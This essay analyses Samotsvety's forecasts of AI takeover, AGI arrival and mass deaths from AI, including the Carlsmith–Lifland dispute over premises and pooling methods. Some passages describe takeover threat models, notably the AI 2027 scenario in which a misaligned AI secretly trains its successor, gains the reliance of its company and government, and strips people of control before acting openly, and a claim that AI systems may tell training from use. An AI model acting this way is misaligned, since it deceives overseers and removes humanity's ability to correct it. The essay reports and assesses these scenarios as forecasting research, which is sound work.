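Lifland used Carlsmith's method, but in his review of the report he complained that it pushes people towards low estimates. The six premises describe steps towards a disaster, and the reader has to judge whether each one happens. Lifland thought it would often be better to think like a player of a strategy board game, who looks for "win conditions", positions from which victory is fairly secure. In the ultimate winning position for AI, aligned systems would make the world go well and leave almost no chance of anyone building a dangerous rival. In an intermediate one, the major developers might agree to slow down, use safer AI systems to police dangerous ones, and put a great deal of work into alignment.

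He gave two reasons to expect a bias. Readers tend to picture one AI system, or one set of systems, and ask whether it would take over, although safety requires that no developer anywhere deploys a system that could. If, for example, 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one would do so is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If their chances were perfectly correlated, it would stay at 5%. A reader thinking of one developer could easily miss this difference.

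The other reason, which Lifland took from Soares, is that very high probabilities feel overconfident, so people avoid them even when they are justified. This lowers the overall probability more when there are more premises. Someone who never goes above 90% on any premise can reach an overall probability of at most 53% with six premises and 73% with three.

Carlsmith had already warned about this second problem in his report, and about two others. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, and he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for this. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with only three premises and gave them 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%. He admitted that this didn't do much to rule out bias, since he was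 used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also pointed out that a short list can hide steps that all have to happen.

In his reply to Lifland's review, Carlsmith objected that win conditions were too broad a target for his report, because the probability of reaching an excellent future depends on whether people misuse aligned AI, whether the future is merely mediocre, and whether some unrelated disaster comes first. He agreed that humanity needs to reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers it, and said he could have emphasised this more. Lifland accepted that unrelated disasters were outside the report's scope, but answered that even someone concerned only with obvious AI catastrophes needs to know which states of the world would be stable enough to prevent them.

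Lifland has a good point about the number of developers, but his alternative can introduce the opposite bias. If a safe outcome requires four things to go right, and a cautious reader gives each of them 80%, the chance of safety is 41% and the risk is 59%. People who dislike high probabilities will underestimate whichever outcome they have split into more steps. Lifland's minimum request, that people make both kinds of estimate and reconcile them, seems sensible. He said that he or Samotsvety might publish forecasts based on win conditions within a few months, but none of the team's three AI forecasts takes that form.

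The dispute also can't explain why Lifland and Carlsmith disagree, because they used the same six premises and Lifland got 30% while Carlsmith got 5%.

### How far the answer moves

The premises rest on very different kinds of evidence. Those about timelines and incentives rest at least partly on trends anyone can check, such as the growth of computing power and the usefulness of more general systems. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* restates Carlsmith's argument in a way that makes some of it easier to test.

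One claim in this 2023 review is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can look for this knowledge in existing systems, but they can't test permanent human disempowerment by experiment.

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment, the two premises that matter most to the gap, have the weakest support of this kind in Lifland's account. His comparison with a child hiring a chief executive explains why judging a more capable agent is hard, but it leaves out some advantages that developers have. Unlike the child, they shape the character of the systems they judge and can test copies of them in thousands of staged situations. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the popular comparison between humans and chimpanzees, noting that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process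 that produces advanced AI. He adds that this control may or may not be good enough. For disempowerment, Lifland offers an intuition about the range of possible capabilities, but no precedent or measurement.

Changing these two premises in the 2100 version, and leaving the other four alone, gives the following results.

| Alignment difficulty | Disempowerment | Chance of catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
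| 75% (Lifland) | 80% (Lifland) | 35% |
| 37.5% (halved) | 80% | 17% |
| 75% | 40% (halved) | 17% |
| 37.5% (halved) | 40% (halved) | 9% |
| 95% | 95% | 52% |

These two premises stand out because informed people disagree about them by a factor of two or more, though halving any other premise would also halve the total. Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer of Carlsmith's report, put alignment difficulty at only 15%, partly because he thought it might be easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. Substituting his figure would lower Lifland's 35% to 7%. Lifland had read Garfinkel's review and didn't find it very persuasive.

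The table also shows what it would take for Lifland to reach either end of the 10% to 90% range in which he said he could end up. He would get close to 10% by moving roughly to Carlsmith's original view on two premises. Reaching 90% is much harder, because he would need to give the timelines premise 90%, the highest figure he considered plausible for TAI, and then be certain of every later step. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own premises, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, which includes Lifland's 30%.

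### Lifland's later views

Lifland later joined the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, where he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. He discussed it in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026. It was recorded some months earlier, since the scenario that the AI Futures Project published that July was still unfinished at the time. The views below are his later ones and did not inform the 2022 forecasts.

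In the ending of *AI 2027* that its writers considered more likely, misaligned AI systems gain control and then kill almost everyone in 2030. Lifland told AXRP that the writers had no forecasting model for this part comparable to the ones they built for AI progress. Misalignment was the team's median view at the start, and he described himself as "generally confused" about the chance that alignment would go well. He had since tried a very simple model that based the chance of success on how much computing power a company devotes to alignment and how well its leaders make decisions. He thought the essential part was still missing, a way to work out which goals a given training process would produce. He also lacked such a method in 2022, when he gave his 75% for alignment difficulty.

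The scenario does give a more concrete account of disempowerment. A misaligned system stays inside the company that built it because most of the computing power is there. It secretly trains its successor to serve its own goals, and the company and the government come to rely on its advice. People lose control more than two years before it does anything openly hostile. No trillion-dollar failure happens beforehand as a warning, so in a future like this one, Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises would hardly be separate steps.

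Lifland also said he was less than 50% confident that a misaligned AI would kill all humans, because keeping people alive would take very few of its resources and it might care about them slightly. In 2022 he had been 90% confident that the vast majority of takeovers would cause extinction or be practically as bad. The two statements are compatible because an existential catastrophe can leave survivors, and his 35% is therefore not a probability of extinction.

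Lifland says his median date for AGI was in the mid-2030s about a year before *AI 2027* came out, and around 2031 when it was published. It then moved back to 2035, with superintelligence in 2036. AGI here means AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which differs from both definitions Samotsvety used. One reason for the later date was an error in the original model that led it to overestimate how much AI would speed up AI research.

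He has since moved in the other direction, toward earlier dates. The group's forecasts are for an earlier milestone, when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the interview, Lifland's median for this was 2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, which would put his in 2030 or 2031. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had moved slightly earlier again, and that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

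Expecting APS-AI sooner would not by itself change his 2022 estimate of takeover by 2100 much. If he now considered APS-AI by 2100 certain and kept his other five figures, the product would rise from 35% to 44%. For a larger change, he would have to revise his views on what happens after such systems exist. He gave no new probability of takeover in the interview.

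## The January 2023 forecasts of when AGI arrives

Four months after the survey, Samotsvety updated its forecasts of when AGI would arrive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had requested the update while preparing a review of forecasts of transformative AI. The forecasters met on 21 January 2023, and Samotsvety published the results three days later. This time the write-up gave each forecaster's answers, with labels in place of names. It included no question about takeover or existential catastrophe, so the team did not revise its 2022 risk figures to go with the new dates.

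### Reading the Turing test "in spirit"

The forecasters estimated when someone would first develop a system able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a very knowledgeable person who can consult experts. The instruction to read this "in spirit" presumably meant imagining a system with the general competence such a test is meant to measure, and ignoring quirks of style that might reveal it as a machine.

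A commenter on Samotsvety's post, aogara, found the test an odd thing to forecast, because AI might transform the economy without passing it, or pass it without having much economic effect. An AI that passed might also pose no great danger if it had no goals of its own or couldn't overpower humanity. Misha Yagudin, one of the post's three authors, pointed to the instruction to read the definition in spirit. That answer deals fairly well with an AI that transforms the economy but fails the test, but less well with one that passes and changes little, because a system can have all the competence the test requires and still go unused. aogara replied that people treat AGI too much as a single thing, when different routes to it carry different risks.

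aogara would rather have seen forecasts of economic growth, of existential risk itself, or of the first year in which the world uses over 30% more energy than in any earlier year. The energy question, which Matthew Barnett wrote for Metaculus, would also detect an AI that seized the world's resources while the human economy collapsed. Nuño Sempere, another of the post's authors, objected to GDP as a measure because it misses much of the value that technology creates, as with Wikipedia.

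### The eight forecasts

| Forecaster | AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Year of 10% chance | Year of 50% chance | Year of 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2028 | 2034 | None |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2027 | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2025 | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2025 | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2025 | 2035 | None |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2026 | 2037 | 2250 |
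| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2026 | 2050 | 2200 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |
| Average | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |

The labels skip F2, with no explanation in the write-up. The last row is an ordinary average, without the trimming Lifland used in 2022.

Six of the eight forecasters expected the chance of AGI to reach 50% between 2034 and 2039. F8 and F9 gave much later dates, which pulled the average to 2041, while the median was 2038. The forecasters agreed more closely than in the 2022 survey. Their highest odds for AGI by 2050 were about four times the lowest, compared with 21 times for AGI within 20 years in 2022. This may be partly because the group was smaller and partly because it had met, since people tend to give more similar answers just after discussing a question.

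They disagreed more about what would happen if AGI hadn't arrived by 2050. F4 gave a 42% chance of no AGI by then, and 35 of those 42 percentage points were for AGI arriving by 2100. F1 gave a 25% chance of no AGI by 2050, but only 3 of those 25 points were for arrival by 2100. For F1, a world without AGI in 2050 was probably one where something had gone badly wrong.

Some forecasters also seem not to have checked their answers for consistency. F1 gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2028, 39% by 2030 and 50% by 2034. That implies a rise of 29 percentage points in about two years, then only 11 over the next four. F1 may have had a reason for this, but it seems more likely that being asked for a probability prompted slightly different intuitions than being asked for a year.

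A reader, EdoArad, found that a simple curve fits the answers well, apart from the two missing years:

P(AGI by year y) = ½ log₁₀(y − 2022) − 0.15

On this curve, the chance that AGI has arrived rises by about 15 percentage points each time the number of years since 2022 doubles, from about 30% after eight years to 45% after 16 and 60% after 32. The formula isn't based on a theory and would eventually pass 100%, but it summarises the group's view. The forecasters thought AGI was most likely to arrive fairly soon, with each later year less likely than the one before.

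### What the published intervals measure

Beside the average 50% year of 2041, Samotsvety printed a "95% CI" (confidence interval) of 2024 to 2059. It would be natural to read this as a 95% chance that AGI arrives between those years, but the interval measures how much the forecasters differed from one another. A footnote gives the method, which is to take the average and go 1.96 standard deviations either way:

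2041 ± 1.96 × 8.99 years ≈ 2024 to 2059

If the answers followed a bell curve, about 95% of similar forecasters would put the year by which AGI is 50% likely in that range. If all eight had answered 2041, the range would have shrunk to a single year, even though each would still have thought AGI equally likely to come before or after 2041.

The problem is clearest in the interval for the 90% year, which runs from 2008 to 2320 and so begins 15 years before the forecast was made. The formula produces this impossible date because the answers are so spread out and so far from a bell curve.

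The last three columns of the table show the forecasters' uncertainty about the date itself. On average, they gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2026 and a 90% chance by 2164. The middle 80% of their probability therefore covers about 138 years, four times the width of the interval beside 2041.

### The missing 90% years and the Taiwan footnote

F1 and F6 gave no year by which AGI was 90% likely, because both put the chance of it ever arriving at between 80% and 90%. F1's reason was that a catastrophe might leave civilisation unable to recover, though F1 was very unsure of the figure. F6 cited existential risks other than misaligned AI, and added that advanced AI could increase these risks, for example if a government used it in the command of nuclear weapons.

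The average of 2164 covers only the six forecasters who expected to reach 90% at some point. If the other two are counted as "never", an average can't be calculated, but the median falls between 2200 and 2250. Quoting 2164 as the year by which Samotsvety is 90% sure of AGI therefore overstates the group's confidence.

The 31% probability of AGI by 2030 depends heavily on whether China blockades or invades Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. This is a geopolitical question, closer to the team's usual work than AI forecasting is. In another footnote, Samotsvety estimated that AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without such a conflict, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If "20% more likely" means multiplying by 1.2, the probability without a conflict is about 37%. For both figures to be right, the chance of a conflict must be at least one in six, which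 is its value if a conflict would rule out AGI by 2030 altogether (5/6 × 37% = 31%). If the chance of a conflict were one in four, the probability of AGI by 2030 given a conflict would be about 12%.

### Why the dates moved

Samotsvety gave three reasons for the change since September. The forecasters had spent more time on the arguments, including how much to worry that the arguments they hear are a biased selection. They now relied less on base rates. They had also used the latest AI systems a lot, watched other people build applications on them, and seen Microsoft negotiate another multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI.

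These base rates come from methods that deliberately ignore most of what is known about AI. The simplest, Laplace's law, estimates the chance of something that has never happened from the number of times it has failed to happen. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is m/(n + m + 1). If each year from 1956, when AI research began as a field, to 2022 counts as one failed attempt, the chance of success in the following 20 years is 20/88, or 23%. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" refine the method, partly by starting from a more sensible chance of success on the first attempt. In Epoch AI's review, they put the chance at only 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

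Some of the team still gave these methods substantial weight in 2023, but the group as a whole had moved towards imagining how AI would progress year by year and considering how likely a slowdown or a war over Taiwan was. Such a shift can change a forecast a lot without any news about AI. For example, if a forecaster gets 10% from base rates and 60% from thinking about the technology directly, weighting the two equally gives 35%, while giving the direct estimate four fifths of the weight gives 50%.

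Only the experience with current systems and the investment news were clearly new evidence. The other two reasons are about how to weigh arguments the forecasters already had, and an outsider can't easily judge whether they weighed them better in January than in September.

### How large the change was

Samotsvety described its 2022 figures as "a bit lower" than the new ones. That is fair for AGI by 2100, which rose from 73% to 81%, but it understates the change for the earlier date. In 2022 the team gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years, or by late 2042. The new forecasts put a 50% chance of AGI at 2041 on average, which implies about a 51% chance by late 2042 and more than doubles the odds. Their chance of AGI reaches 32% in about 2031, some 11 years earlier than before. Epoch AI more accurately called the new timelines "significantly shorter".

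Even the answers of F9, the most sceptical of the eight forecasters about the next few decades, imply a chance of about 36% that AGI arrives by 2042, if a straight line is drawn between the points F9 gave. That is higher than the whole team's pooled figure from four months earlier.

The pooling method doesn't explain the rise, because applying the 2022 method to the new answers gives almost the same results as the plain averages: 30% by 2030, 64% by 2050 and 82% by 2100. The change in membership could explain more, since eleven people answered in 2022 and only eight in 2023. If three people dropped out and all three had given the lowest 2022 answer of 10%, the other eight would have had a pooled forecast of about 45% in 2022. But this is an extreme case, and Samotsvety reported that the two groups were very similar.

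The definition of AGI also changed, though Samotsvety did not mention this among its reasons. The 2022 definition required AI to have transformed the world, while the 2023 one required only that someone had developed a capable enough system. Such a system should usually come before the transformation, because companies need time to adopt a technology and regulators can delay it. If the transformation came five years after the first capable system, the old forecast of 32% by late 2042 should be compared with the new forecast for late 2037, which is about 43%. Of the 19-point rise, 11 points would then reflect a real change of mind and eight would come from the new definition.

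The difference in definition could explain the whole rise only if the lag were about 11 years. Even then, it would explain only half of the smaller increase for 2100, because the forecasts rise so slowly around that date that 11 years change them by about four points. Some capable systems might never transform the economy, which would widen the gap between the definitions. Nobody asked the forecasters how long they expected the lag to be, so any split between the effect of the definition and a change in their views is a guess, but they very likely did come to expect AGI sooner.

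### How Epoch used the forecasts

Epoch's review, by Keith Wynroe, David Atkinson and Jaime Sevilla, compares five forecasts based on explicit models with five based on judgment. Eight Epoch staff members divided 100% of their trust among the forecasts in each group. Samotsvety's forecast received the largest average share among those based on judgment.

| Forecast based on judgment | Average weight | AGI or TAI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
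|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety (as refitted by Epoch) | 40% | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 23% | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 17% | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 12% | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers, 2022 | 8% | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| All five, weighted | | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 |

Five of the eight staff put Samotsvety first, two preferred Cotra's forecast and one preferred Metaculus. Epoch attributes the high weights for Samotsvety and Metaculus to its staff's familiarity with both and relatively high trust in their forecasting. The weights therefore reflect reputation, which Samotsvety had earned mostly on questions with much shorter horizons, and are not separate evidence that the dates are right. The five forecasts are also not independent, and Epoch cautions that they don't all define AGI or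 TAI in the same way.

Epoch's figures for Samotsvety differ from the team's own because Atkinson pooled the answers differently. He fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's answers and then combined the curves using the geometric mean of the odds. This gives a probability for every year, but it distorts the earliest and latest dates. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent F1 and F6's view that AGI may never arrive. Partly for that reason, Epoch's forecast reaches 90% in 2104, 60 years earlier than Samotsvety's average. It reaches 10% in 2024, although none of the eight forecasters gave a year before 2025. Epoch acknowledges that such curves will fail to capture some of what forecasters believe. The team's own averages are safer to quote for most purposes, at least up to 2100.

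### Public forecasts since then

ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) dates the forecasts of a 10% chance of AGI by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2041 to January 2026. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that eight Samotsvety forecasters updated their estimates that month. Both articles appear to describe the January 2023 forecasts but give the wrong year.

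Metaculus is more useful for seeing how opinion has moved, because its users can revise their forecasts at any time. Its questions set different bars, however:

- Weakly general AI: a single system can do a range of tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the examples of solving SAT maths problems from a picture and exploring every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.
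- General AI: a single system must, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, according to the copy of the criteria in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It also needs robotic abilities, which Samotsvety's definition doesn't require.
- A long adversarial Turing test: Samotsvety built its definition on this question, which requires the AI to seem more human than only a fifth of the human participants, rather than a third.

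Around the middle of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for weakly general AI was September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. For general AI, the median was November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) is the closest match to Samotsvety's question, but it has far fewer forecasters. In October 2025, it had 175 forecasters and a median of May 2029.

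These dates are much earlier than Samotsvety's 2041, but the gap is recent. In October 2022, Epoch recorded a Metaculus median of 2039, apparently on the general AI question, which roughly agreed with the team's forecast. By mid-2026 the Metaculus median had moved to a date about nine years earlier. Samotsvety has published no new dates, so it is unclear whether its forecasters as a group have also changed their views.

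Metaculus users' forecasts have moved both earlier and later. When The Decoder reported on the weaker milestone, they expected it in January 2026, whereas a year before they had expected it in October 2042. The milestone was not reached by January 2026. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, the Metaculus community moved its AGI date later between 2025 and 2026, while every forecaster it tracked who made an update between January and April 2026 moved earlier. Superforecasters expect AGI much later than Metaculus users do. Their median was 2047, assuming AGI arrives this century, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026.

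## The October 2024 forecasts of mass deaths from AI

On 22 October 2024, 21 months after its previous AI forecast, Samotsvety published probabilities for sixteen kinds of disaster, from wars and pandemics to asteroid impacts and an alien invasion. For each one, the forecasters estimated the chance that it would directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. Their pooled estimate for AI was 10%.

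The team drew up the list to help guide Sentinel, an organisation that watches for early signs of large catastrophes and tries to respond. Shortly before the exercise, Sentinel described itself as a foresight team of top Samotsvety forecasters and a separate emergency response team. The forecasters would follow current events and alert the responders when a risk looked high enough. Nuño Sempere, who wrote up the forecasts, also writes Sentinel's newsletter.

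The seven contributors were Jonathan Mann, Jack Chen, Eli Lifland, Vidur Kapur, Chinmay Ingalavi, Tolga Bilge and Sempere. The write-up lists individual answers without names or labels, so nobody outside the team can tell who gave which figure or reliably match one person's answers to the war and AI questions. It gives only six answers to the AI question.

The forecasters seem to have put less work into this exercise than into the 2022 survey, for which they had discussed Carlsmith's report over several weeks. Sempere notes that they became terser towards the end of the list. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post, *how likely are various precursors of existential risk*, a commenter apparently from the team calls the work "pretty casual" and says it is easy to imagine a version with 10 or 100 times the effort.

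### The six answers

The six forecasters put the chance of mass deaths from AI by late 2034 at 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Because these estimates vary so widely, the pooled figure depends a lot on how they are combined.

| Method | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the probabilities | 8.7% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 9.7% |
| Geometric mean of the odds, without the highest and lowest answers | 11% |
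| Median | 13% |
| Ordinary average | 17% |

Samotsvety's detailed entry for AI gives 9.7%, which the summary table rounds to 10%. The entry labels this a geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities, but that label is wrong, because the geometric mean of the probabilities is 8.7%. The introduction to the post correctly describes the method as the geometric mean of the odds:

- Product of the six odds: 0.0101 × 0.0204 × 0.111 × 0.190 × 0.538 × 0.667 = 0.00000157
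- Sixth root: 0.108
- Pooled probability: 0.108/1.108 = 9.7%

The mislabelling makes little difference here, but the choice between odds and an ordinary average matters a lot. The two highest answers account for 72% of the ordinary average (75 of the 104 percentage points in the total), whereas the geometric mean gives the two lowest answers much more influence. The ordinary average, 17%, is the appropriate figure for someone who thinks one of the six answers is right but has no idea which.

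Unlike in 2022, Samotsvety kept the highest and lowest answers. Dropping them would have raised the result by only about one percentage point.

### One forecaster's route to 40%

One forecaster explained how they reached 40%. They split the next ten years into futures with and without artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far above human ability, and used three estimates:

- ASI arrives within ten years: 0.4
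- AI causes a million deaths, given ASI: 0.7
- AI causes a million deaths, given no ASI: 0.2

The total is the sum over the two kinds of future:

P = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40

Futures with ASI account for 70% of this forecaster's risk. Their answer would have been 70% if they had been certain of ASI within ten years, and 20% if they had thought it impossible. Even 20% would have been higher than four of the other five answers.

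The 0.7 covers misuse and wars fought with AI as well as takeover. The forecaster assumed that such wars would count, and did not say how much each of the three contributed. The 0.2 for futures without ASI covers AI-powered war and misuse, which the forecaster thought more likely if developers got somewhat close to ASI.

A 40% chance of ASI by 2034 was also high by the team's previous standards. The curve fitted to its January 2023 forecasts gives about a 39% chance of AGI by 2034, using the Turing-test definition. This forecaster gave superintelligence about the same chance as the earlier group gave a much less capable system. They may have come to expect AI sooner since 2023, or may always have expected it sooner than the others, and they may not have taken part in the 2023 exercise at all.

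### The other forecasters' reasons

Another forecaster wrote that their estimate moved between 0.2% and 20%, and that perhaps they should poll themselves and take the geometric average. The geometric average of those two figures is 2%, and the ordinary average is about 10%. Both 2% and 10% are among the six published answers. Either could be this forecaster's, and the choice of average could determine which.

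Such changes of mood could noticeably affect the team's result. Suppose the 2% did come from this forecaster. The pooled figure would have been 14% if they had answered on a day when 20% felt right, and 7% on a day when 0.2% felt right.

One comment relied on three Metaculus forecasts: a 5% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, a 50% chance that such a catastrophe happens by 2035 if it happens at all, and a 25% chance that AI causes a thousand deaths or $200 billion in damage by 2032. Multiplying the first two gives a 2.5% chance that AI kills some 800 million people by 2035. A million deaths should be more likely than that, but less likely than a thousand deaths or a large financial loss, so the forecasts suggest a probability between 2.5% and 25%, ignoring the small differences in dates.

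That range is a useful rough check, but only two of the six answers, 10% and 16%, fall within it. The range comes from other people's judgments about the same future and is not a base rate in the usual sense, since AI has never caused a disaster of this size. Samotsvety recruited some of its members from Metaculus, so the two groups may not be fully independent.

The remaining comments give little detail. One forecaster wrote only "Superintelligence soon and quite dangerous". Two forecasters commented on overlap between the categories, and one of them was unsure whether a war caused by AI should count as an AI catastrophe.

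### Which deaths count

The categories overlap, so the AI figure includes wars fought with AI weapons and pandemics started with AI-designed pathogens, if they are deadly enough. An AI takeover would count if it killed enough people quickly enough.

The threshold is a million deaths in a single year, so the forecasts would exclude a takeover that killed no one, even if humanity permanently lost control of its future. They would also exclude a disaster that killed 900,000 people a year for ten years. The forecasters treated the threshold as high. In the comments on war, one noted that the Rwandan genocide, which killed about 800,000 people in roughly 100 days, would fall short, and another noted that the war in Ukraine had never reached a million deaths in a year.

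A disaster that killed everyone would count the same as one that killed 1.1 million people, and the 10% figure doesn't show how the forecasters divided their probability between the two. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly noted that some calamities on the list are much more likely than others to kill over 100 million people.

The wording is less clear about how directly AI must cause the deaths. If two countries fought a conventional war because each feared the other would build ASI first, AI would be the reason for the war but might not kill anyone directly. The question covers "direct deaths", which suggests that such a war would not count. But the write-up does not define the term, and its model for volcanoes includes deaths from the wider turmoil after an eruption. The forecasters may therefore have applied different rules.

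This ambiguity probably affects individual answers more than the pooled one. For example, if leaving out AI-driven wars had lowered the 40% answer to 23%, the pooled figure would have fallen only from 9.7% to 8.6%.

### AI compared with war, pandemics and biological weapons

AI came fifth in the summary table, behind war, natural pandemics, "the unexpected" (anything not on the list) and a third world war. AI ranked far above the deliberate use of biological weapons.

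| Calamity | Published figure | Individual answers | Highest odds divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 20%, 20%, 21.5%, 25%, 40% | 2.7 |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10%, 21.6%, 24%, 25%, 28%, 30% | 3.9 |
| Third world war | 12% | 10%, 10%, 12%, 40% | 6 |
| AI | 10% | 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35%, 40% | 66 |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2%, 2%, 2.5% | 1.3 |

The listed answers pool to 25% for war and 15% for a third world war, matching the detailed entries. The summary table's figures are lower, probably because they include an extra answer to each question. The table gives wider ranges, starting at 18% for war and 5% for a third world war, and adding those two values to the listed answers lowers the pooled results to about 23% and 12%.

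The forecasters agreed much more closely about war and natural pandemics than about AI, probably because wars and pandemics have a long historical record and AI has nothing comparable. One forecaster used data on wars from 1400 to 2000 to estimate a 21.5% chance of deaths at the required rate, and most of the other answers were close to that. For pandemics, the write-up lists four large enough in the last hundred years: Covid, HIV/AIDS, the Hong Kong flu and the 1957–1958 influenza. At that rate, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − (1 − 0.04)¹⁰, or 33.5%. The forecasters could then adjust for better medicine, more travel and people's reluctance to accept restrictions after Covid.

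Some of the war risk is also AI risk, so the ranking shouldn't be read as comparing two separate dangers, with war about twice as likely to kill a million people. One comment on war used another probability tree: a 40% chance of ASI within ten years, a 60% chance of a sufficiently deadly war in that case because of the instability ASI would cause, and a 25% chance of such a war otherwise. This gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 39%. The 40% answer for war very likely came from this forecaster, who also seems to have given 40% for AI.

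If so, the two disasters must happen together in some futures. In futures with ASI, this person gave a 60% chance of mass deaths from war and a 70% chance of mass deaths from AI. These add up to 130%, so both must happen in at least 30% of those futures. Across both branches of the tree, their answers imply a chance of between 43% and 67% that at least one of the two disasters happens. Adding their answers would give 79%.

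If AI helped someone make a biological weapon that killed a million people, the event would count as both an AI disaster and a biological weapons disaster. It can't be more likely than a biological weapons disaster of any kind, so at the published figures, such events could account for at most 2.2 of the 10 percentage points for AI. The rest would have to come from other causes, such as war, accidents or a takeover without biological weapons.

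But the forecasters may not have been that consistent. Only three answered the question about biological weapons, while six answered the one about AI. A forecaster who imagined a misaligned AI releasing a pathogen may have counted it under AI and forgotten it when thinking about biological weapons. The forecaster with the war tree admitted that takeovers might be hard to classify. One comment on biological weapons did mention that specialised AI systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, could make extreme attacks possible.

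For Sentinel's purposes, Sempere highlighted war rather than AI. He was struck by how high the probability of war was and how little attention it received in the team's circles. A reader suggested that those circles may neglect war because they care more about extinction over the next century than about a million deaths in a single year.

### Why 10% is not a revision of 25%

The 10% is compatible with the 25% that Samotsvety gave to misaligned takeover in 2022, because the two questions differed. The 2022 question covered the period to 2100, counted takeovers without deaths, and excluded AI-driven wars and misuse. It also assumed that no catastrophe came before APS-AI, a condition the 2024 question did not have.

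A forecaster could therefore give both answers without changing their mind. Suppose someone gives takeover by 2100 a 25% chance, expects a fifth of that risk to fall before late 2034, and thinks half of those early takeovers would kill a million people within a year. Takeover contributes 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 2.5%, to their 2024 answer. If AI-driven wars and misuse add 7.5 percentage points, the total is 10%.

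A forecaster who had doubled their probability of takeover could still arrive at the same total. If the chance of takeover by 2100 is 50%, a tenth of that risk falls before late 2034, and the same share of takeovers is deadly, the contribution is again 2.5%. The 2024 figure therefore doesn't show whether the forecasters' views on takeover had changed, or in which direction. Only four people took part in both exercises, so even a repeat of the original question would have been hard to interpret.

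### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Neither Samotsvety nor Sentinel is known to have published a new probability of takeover, extinction or mass deaths from AI in 2025 or 2026. Sentinel is the more active of the two, and its large archive of weekly newsletters may include such a probability. Sentinel produces the newsletter by scanning millions of news items a week, using language models to pick out the important ones, and asking its forecasters for probabilities.

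Most of the questions have short deadlines and definite answers. The closest to AI risk are about cyberattacks, which the forecasters considered in April 2026 after Anthropic had described its Mythos model as too dangerous to release. Sempere (2026) reported three estimates for the year to 20 April 2027:

- A 14% chance that a cyberattack or campaign of attacks causes over $15 billion in damage, with a range of 5% to 25%.
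- A 5% chance that the damage from such an attack or campaign reaches at least $78 billion.
- A 1.6% chance that one leads the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to close at least 27% below its earlier level within ten trading days.

None of these questions requires AI involvement or counts deaths. The forecasters cited three computer worms that spread by email in the early 2000s as precedents for $15 billion in damage. If those were the only such attacks since 2000, the historical rate would be about 12% a year, so an estimate of 14% does not alone show that they expected AI to make much difference.

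A survey of experts from outside the team is less similar to the 2024 exercise than it looks, because its definition of catastrophe was not limited to deaths. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the respondents gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, including 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The survey defined a catastrophe as over a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the threshold for deaths. Sentinel's estimate for $78 billion in damage from cyberattacks, at a constant 5% a year, would give 23% over five years even if nobody died.

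## How the risk figures depend on when AGI arrives

Samotsvety's headline figures were 38% and 25% in 2022 and 10% in 2024, but the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the team became less worried about AI. The table shows why, using the main results of Samotsvety's 2022 survey, 2023 update and 2024 forecasts.

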